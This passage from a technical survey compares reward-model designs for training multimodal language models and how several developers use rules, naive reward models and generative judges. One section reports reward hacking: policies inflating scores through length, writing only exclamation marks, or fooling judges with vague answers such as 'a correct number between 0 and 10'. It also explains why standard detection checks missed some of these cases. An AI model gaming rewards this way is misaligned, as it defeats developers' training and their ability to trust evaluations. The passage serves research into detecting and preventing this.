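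Even the trained judge's small advantage may be partly an artefact. LLaVA-Critic learned to imitate GPT-4o's scores using evaluation prompts from WildVision, LLaVA-in-the-Wild and MMHal-Bench, and GPT models also grade these tests. The policy was therefore trained to score well with a close imitation of its grader. On LiveBench, which was not a source of those prompts, LLaVA-Critic's lead over the untrained judge was 0.5 points.

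The kind of response a reward model scores highly can matter more than the model's overall accuracy. The naive LLaVA-RLHF reward model led to the lowest conversation scores of the four but the best result on MMHal-Bench, which tests hallucination. Its annotators had prioritized avoiding hallucinations. Xiong and colleagues found a sharper contrast with an older policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Rewards from RLAIF-V, a method for reducing hallucination, raised the policy's MMHal-Bench score from 1.94 to 3.04 but lowered its WildVision score from 20.4 to 19.2. Rewards from LLaVA-Critic raised the policy's original scores to 2.07 and 29.2. RLAIF-V used more than three times as many prompts, but that can't explain why each method did better on a different test.

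### How well do benchmarks predict the result?

Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-RewardBench*, measured the relationship across several reward models. Their benchmark has 1,375 preference pairs about prompts that combine text, sound and images or video. It is separate from Jin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

The policy, MiniCPM-o-2.6, wrote up to 16 responses to each question, and each reward model selected one. Chan and colleagues compared the reward models' benchmark scores with the accuracy of the selected responses. The correlation was 0.94 on OmniBench, one of the four sources of the benchmark's questions, and 0.72 on DailyOmni, which is not a source.

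Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation between reward models that a straight-line fit to benchmark scores accounts for, which is about 88% on familiar questions and 52% on unfamiliar ones. The second figure is more relevant to a developer whose prompts differ from the benchmark's, but it is imprecise if it rests on only a few models. With eight models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.72 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.95.

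Chan and colleagues chose reward models from different performance tiers, with average accuracies on the full benchmark ranging from 40% to 84%. A wide range makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The benchmark may reliably separate a poor reward model from a good one without showing which of two models, at 80% and 82%, will give better results.

All of these reward models were MLLMs prompted to give verdicts or scores, so the study did not test whether the relationship holds for reward heads. It also used only best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of 16 ordinary responses and the policy does not change. In reinforcement learning, the policy can move towards responses unlike any in the benchmark, and a reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses may not be accurate on those.

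### Using margins to adjust DPO

MM-RLHF-Reward, the critic-based model, has a more limited role in MM-DPO, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced with it. People rank the responses, and the reward model only adjusts how strongly each pair affects training. Ordinary DPO uses the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (change in log P(chosen) − change in log P(rejected)))

Each change is measured from the starting model, and β is a constant. MM-DPO makes β depend on the margin between the reward model's two scores:

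margin = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

β = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−k × margin)))

The default values are β₀ = 0.1 and w = k = 0.5. With these, β is 0.100 for a pair with a margin of 0, 0.120 for a margin of 1, and 0.143 for a margin of 4. It stays below 0.15 for any margin. This matters because MM-DPO trains on every pair of responses with different ranks, including closely ranked pairs such as third and fourth place.

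The larger β gives confident pairs a higher weight, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe, but only early in training. The first update on a pair is proportional to β. Once the difference between the two changes in log probability exceeds about 10, a pair with β = 0.15 has less effect than one with β = 0.1, because its loss is already close to zero.

MM-DPO also prevents β from falling below 0.1. Without that limit, a margin below −2.2 would make β negative and train the policy towards the rejected response. Because of the limit, a pair on which the reward model contradicts the annotators has the same β as a pair with a margin of zero. MM-DPO can therefore emphasise pairs that look reliable, but it can't reduce the influence of pairs that look mislabelled.

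On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the method raised the WildVision win rate from 15.2% to 37.2% and the OCRBench score for reading text from 62.3% to 69.3%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9% on average. Scores on MME-RealWorld, which uses high-resolution images, fell by about one point. Zhang, Yu and colleagues think this is because their data contain few such images.

The safety result is an example of a policy improving without an accurate reward model. MM-RLHF-Reward ranks only 66% of the safety pairs correctly on its own benchmark, and it ranks every pair correctly for only one safety prompt in six. The human rankings must have supplied most of the useful signal. In a smaller ablation, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the changing β improved on ordinary DPO, but margins calculated from the policy's own probabilities did not help.

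### When the reward model ranks the policy's own responses

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also had a reward model, instead of people, rank eight responses that LLaVA-OneVision-7B generated for each prompt, then used the resulting pairs for DPO. Better reward models improved the results marginally, but the results were still far worse than with the human-ranked pairs.

This doesn't show that human rankings alone made the difference, because the responses also came from different models. The human-ranked set contains responses from stronger models such as GPT-4o, along with some corrections by the annotators. A policy can learn things from those responses that never appear in its own. Having people rank the policy's eight responses, or using the reward model to rank the stronger models' responses, would separate the two effects.

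Zhang, Yu and colleagues name the policy's limited ability as one cause. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of its responses were wrong. If a policy has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, eight attempts will include at least one right answer only 34% of the time. In the other 66% of cases, even a perfect reward model has no correct response to choose.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that comprehensive self-improvement is currently unrealistic for small MLLMs. Later evidence suggests that this is too pessimistic. A 3-billion-parameter policy improved on all nine scores when it learned from its own responses, using BaseReward and known answers. Most of the gains were small, though, and the largest (5.6 points on WildVision) was in conversation, where Zhang, Yu and colleagues had also found that sampling several responses worked well.

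### Reward hacking

A reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps changing, so the policy has many chances to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies this imbalance as one cause of reward hacking in image generation. Another cause is that GRPO normalizes rewards within a group, which can magnify negligible differences between them.

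Suppose four responses receive rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the rewards had been 3, 2, 2 and 1. It therefore updates the policy as strongly for a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, as for a difference of 1.

This problem affects the three kinds of reward differently. A naive reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so GRPO nearly always reinforces some responses over others. When all the responses are equally correct, a rule that rewards them equally produces no update. Counting a pairwise judge's wins avoids tiny differences in score, but a judge that can't declare ties may still favor one of two equally good responses. These differences don't establish which design is easiest to hack in practice.

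Reward hacking can be obvious, as when one of Yang and colleagues' policies wrote only exclamation marks. Zang and colleagues found a form that is much harder to notice. Without the length filter on IXC-2.5-Reward's training pairs, the policy wrote longer responses and scored higher on all four open-ended tests. Developers can normally detect reward hacking because the reward rises while independent test scores fall. That check failed here, since the tests' AI judges, like the reward model, tend to score long answers higher.

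Best-of-4 selection with the filtered reward model provides a useful comparison:

| Policy and reward model | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Without the length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| With the filter, best of four responses | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

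Selecting from four responses improved the scores about as much as removing the filter did, or more, while lengthening answers by only nine tokens. Higher scores therefore don't require much longer answers, which makes it more plausible that part of the unfiltered policy's gain came from length alone.

*RewardDance* (2025) describes a generative reward model for image generation with up to 26 billion parameters. The model compares a new image with a reference image, and the reward is the probability that its next token is "yes", meaning that the new image is better. To check for reward hacking, the researchers tracked how much the rewards varied late in training. A policy that has settled on one kind of high-scoring image gets almost the same reward every time, so they treat low variance as a sign of hacking. Rewards from their large models still varied widely, which they present as proof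 that these models resist hacking.

That goes further than the evidence allows. High variance suggests that the policy hasn't collapsed onto a single kind of image, but a policy can exploit a reward model and still receive varied rewards. For instance, a policy that earns reward through length will get different rewards as long as its responses differ in length. A stronger test would be to have people rate the policy's outputs at several points in training and check whether their ratings stop rising while the reward keeps rising. For BaseReward and R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues report only the scores after training, so we can't tell from them whether either policy had begun to exploit its reward model.

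## Which designs do developers use to train their own models?

Developers usually combine several kinds of reward. They use rules for answers they can check and mostly generative judges for open-ended prompts. Six Chinese developers described such systems in technical reports between May 2025 and January 2026. Only Xiaomi reported using naive reward models, and none reported a critic-based one. The reports rarely isolate the effect of the reward design, because developers change the data, prompts and rewards together.

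### Seed1.5-VL: comparing each response with a reference

ByteDance uses a generative judge that gives its verdict as a single token to train Seed1.5-VL. During PPO, the judge also receives a reference answer, which is either a known correct answer or the best of several responses from an earlier version of the model, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*.

Comparing each of eight responses with one reference takes eight judgments, or 16 if each pair is judged in both orders, instead of R1-Reward's 56. The judge also sees the reference, which reward benchmarks don't include. Zhang and colleagues tested this design for BaseReward by having it choose between two responses without a reference, so their results may understate how well it works in training.

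ByteDance trained the judge on human rankings and synthetic preferences. To create the synthetic preferences, the team sampled several responses to questions with known answers and ranked the correct ones above the wrong ones. They did this instead of inserting errors into responses because inserted errors leave clues in the wording.

The team used rules to compute rewards for tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, locating objects and visual puzzles. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones to prevent lucky guesses, and removed questions that a model could answer without the image.

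The training settings suggest that ByteDance trusts rules more than its judge. To limit reward hacking, ByteDance applies a small penalty when the policy drifts from the starting model on judged prompts, but it applies none on rule-checked prompts. It also dropped judged prompts on which the best response scored barely above the average, which should reduce training on noise. The judge scores only the final answer, so it doesn't constrain how the policy reasons. ByteDance prefers this judge to a Bradley-Terry model but gives no figures for the comparison in its description of the judge.

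### MiMo-VL: two naive reward models

Xiaomi trained two naive reward models for MiMo-VL-7B, one for text prompts and one for multimodal prompts. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how several models answered each prompt and a stronger MLLM ranked the answers in pairs. Xiaomi used the same prompts to train both the reward models and the policy, so that the reward models would not have to judge answers to unfamiliar prompts.

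A router sends each response to the right reward model or rule. For example, one rule measures how much a predicted box overlaps the correct one, and another checks a count against the known number. Xiaomi scales every reward to between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning with all these rewards raised the model's Elo rating by at least 22 points, with GPT-4o as the judge. A 22-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of

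1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 53%

This is a modest gain in general preference, and Xiaomi doesn't report how much of it came from the naive reward models. The effect on individual tests varied more. The score for finding the right segment of a video, a skill that training rewarded directly through a rule, rose from 38.5 to 50.0. The score on Video-MMMU, which tests knowledge from educational videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3.

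Xiaomi also found that tasks interfered with each other. Reasoning tasks pushed the policy towards longer responses, while counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter ones. This made it hard for joint training to match the results of training on each task alone. Xiaomi names reward hacking and differences in difficulty as other possible causes.

### GLM-4.1V-Thinking: one weak reward spoils the rest

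Zhipu AI designed a separate reward for each domain, because the same answer can be right in one and wrong in another. "43" and "43.0" are equivalent in mathematics, but not when the task is to copy text from an image. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) lists the rewards, including these:

| Domain | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numerical match within a tolerance; for other answers, an exact match or a language model's judgment |
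| Physics | A language model's judgment if the answer has units; otherwise as for mathematics |
| Reading text in images | 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text) |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes that overlap the correct ones enough |
| Long documents | A language model's judgment of whether the meaning matches |

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. If a sign reads "EXIT 25" and the model writes "EXIT 24", the distance is 1, the length is 7 and the reward is 0.86.

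Poorly designed judges were easy to exploit. In pilot experiments, after more than 500 training iterations, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a physics question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model judges accepted these answers even though they had the correct answer for comparison.

One training run had a carefully tuned reward for science and mathematics but weak rewards for other questions about single and multiple images. On the single-image questions, the reward rose but accuracy did not improve. On the multi-image questions, the policy learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the judge. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D dropped sharply, although the science reward itself was not faulty.

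Zhipu blames the multi-image reward for the collapse and concludes that any weak reward can ruin joint training. This is plausible because every task updates the same weights. But two rewards were weak in this run, so it can't show which one caused the collapse. Zhipu's recipe also omits the drift penalty, which may make it easier for a policy to exploit a bad reward.

For open-ended prompts, Zhipu uses a reward model to score the final answer. Zhipu's description doesn't specify whether this model has a reward head or generates its verdict as text, so the design is unclear.

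### Keye-VL: from existing judges to a trained one

Kuaishou first used existing models to judge responses. In the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), unnamed large multimodal models score whether an answer is correct and whether it follows from the reasoning. In the last stage, rules check for repetition and formatting errors, and prompted multimodal large language models grade subjective qualities. The best and worst responses then form preference pairs.

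Two months later, Kuaishou had trained its own generative reward model. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compares two responses. It has two modes, giving its verdict either immediately or after assessing each response on nine dimensions, such as correctness and redundancy. Its training data include MMPR and the R1-Reward pairs, which were also used to train BaseReward.

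The model initially favored long responses. To correct this, Kuaishou ended supervised training with pairs in which the shorter response was better. Such data could teach the opposite bias, but the reinforcement learning stage that followed excluded pairs with very large differences in length.

Kuaishou divides the work between three kinds of reward:

- Rules check formats and other requirements that a program can test.
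- Prompted MLLMs compare a response with a reference answer when a rule would be too rigid.
- The trained reward model scores responses to prompts that have no reference.

A single prompt can use more than one reward method. For example, an instruction to include a keyword and write in a certain style needs a rule to check for the keyword and an MLLM to judge the style.

Keye-VL 1.5 scored 0.51 points higher than its predecessor on Kuaishou's internal test, which uses a five-point scale. Correctness improved by 0.57, but fluency and creativity fell by about 0.25 each. The new model also had different pretraining, so these changes can't be attributed to the trained reward model alone.

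### Judges that don't see the image

Alibaba's newer Qwen3-VL relies even more on existing models. Its first stage of reinforcement learning uses about 30,000 prompts, all for tasks that rules or code can check. For the second stage, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes rules that check whether responses follow formats and instructions, plus a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3, that compares responses with a reference. The developers use trained reward models to filter the fine-tuning data, but don't mention one when describing the reinforcement learning rewards.

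Qwen3 is a text-only model and can't process images, but it may not need to if it has a good reference answer. If the reference describes two red cars in a photograph, a text-only judge can reject a response that counts three. But if the response also mentions a dog that the reference leaves out, the judge can't check whether the photograph shows one. References therefore make up for much of the missing visual information when the judge grades short answers, but less of it for long descriptions, where hallucinations are most likely.

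StepFun also uses a text-only model to verify answers to image questions. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B compares answers to general visual questions with known answers, while geometric rules provide the reward for pointing and locating objects. The verifier also penalises correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, while ByteDance's judge does not.

For open-ended prompts, StepFun's generative reward model compares each response with one from a stronger model. It reasons first and then gives a fine-grained score, which, unlike a simple win or loss, partly reflects how much better one response is than the other. Separate penalties discourage overconfidence and mixing languages, and an invented citation reduces the reward to zero.

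The published settings show how much of the training used each kind of reward:

| Stage | Iterations × prompts × responses | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 600 × 512 × 16 | 4.9 million |
| Open-ended tasks | 300 × 512 × 8 | 1.2 million |
| Checkable tasks, combining several attempts | 500 × 64 × 16 | 0.5 million |

Open-ended tasks therefore accounted for about 18% of the responses.

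### Better ways to check a known answer

A strict rule can reject a correct answer because of its form. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, ByteDance compared two language-model verifiers on human-labelled examples. The simpler one was 82.7% accurate and sometimes failed to treat 2¹⁹ and 524288 as the same number. The other, which reasoned before giving a verdict, was 99.3% accurate. Both had scored at least 98% on their training examples, so the simpler one's weakness appeared only on new examples.

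The effect on the policy can be much smaller. StepFun found that model-based verifiers beat a standard mathematics checker by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks over 450 training steps (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026).

Matching the reward to the task brought a larger gain in *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for visual reasoning. A policy trained with task-specific rewards averaged 57.2, against 51.8 with a single mathematics checker. Captioning and instruction following improved most, as expected, since the checker gives zero to any caption that doesn't match the stored one. Vero's judge, too, receives a reference answer but not the image.

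### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks separately. For a photograph of a street, it might require a response to count three cars, identify the orange one, read the sign correctly and stay under 100 words. If the reward is the share of criteria met, a response that misses only the sign gets 0.75. The rubric's author has already put the visual facts into words, so the judge has less to work out.

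Rubrics are common in research but less common in these developers' multimodal systems. Keye-VL 1.5's lists of constraints are close to rubrics, though they cover instructions more than visual facts. StepFun uses rubrics to grade research reports in *Step 3.5 Flash*. Its judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but the "partially satisfied" marks often differed from experts' judgments, so StepFun converts the three marks into two reward values. This conversion made training converge faster.

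*V-Rubrics* (2026) applies the idea to images, with 50,248 training examples and Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge. In one version, the judge also identifies the sentence each verdict is based on, so training can reward or penalise that sentence instead of the whole response.

Checking many criteria with a large judge takes a lot of compute, but a small reward model may be enough. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. With everything else held constant, the probe trained a better policy on science questions than a larger generative judge did. The judges' accuracy on fixed examples did not fully predict which would train the better policy. A probe works much like a reward head, so the naive design could still be useful for checking individual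 criteria.

### Practice compared with research

| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL (May 2025) | Rules | Trained generative judge with a reference |
| MiMo-VL (June 2025) | Rules | Two naive reward models |
| Keye-VL (July 2025) | Large multimodal models | Rules and prompted MLLMs |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (July 2025) | Rules and language models | Reward model of unstated design |
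| Keye-VL 1.5 (September 2025) | Rules and prompted MLLMs with a reference | Trained generative judge |
| Qwen3-VL (November 2025) | Rules and code | Prompted judges with a reference |
| STEP3-VL-10B (January 2026) | Geometric rules and a language model | Generative judge with a reference |

The oldest system in the table, Seed1.5-VL, and the three newest all use generative judges for open-ended tasks, so it is hard to call this a trend. A clearer change is that developers now use language models to check many answers they once checked with string matching.

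Reference answers remove much of the computation that deterred BaseReward's developers from using generative judges, and a developer with a strong MLLM can use it as a judge without collecting preference pairs. These advantages may explain the preference for generative judges better than any difference in accuracy. None of the six developers reports training the same policy once with a naive reward model and once with a generative one.

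Developers' practice matches the research more closely on the value of known answers. All six combine tasks that have checkable answers with tasks that need judgment. But they mostly use one kind of reward for each task, while BaseReward's hybrid applies both a rule and a reward model to the same question.
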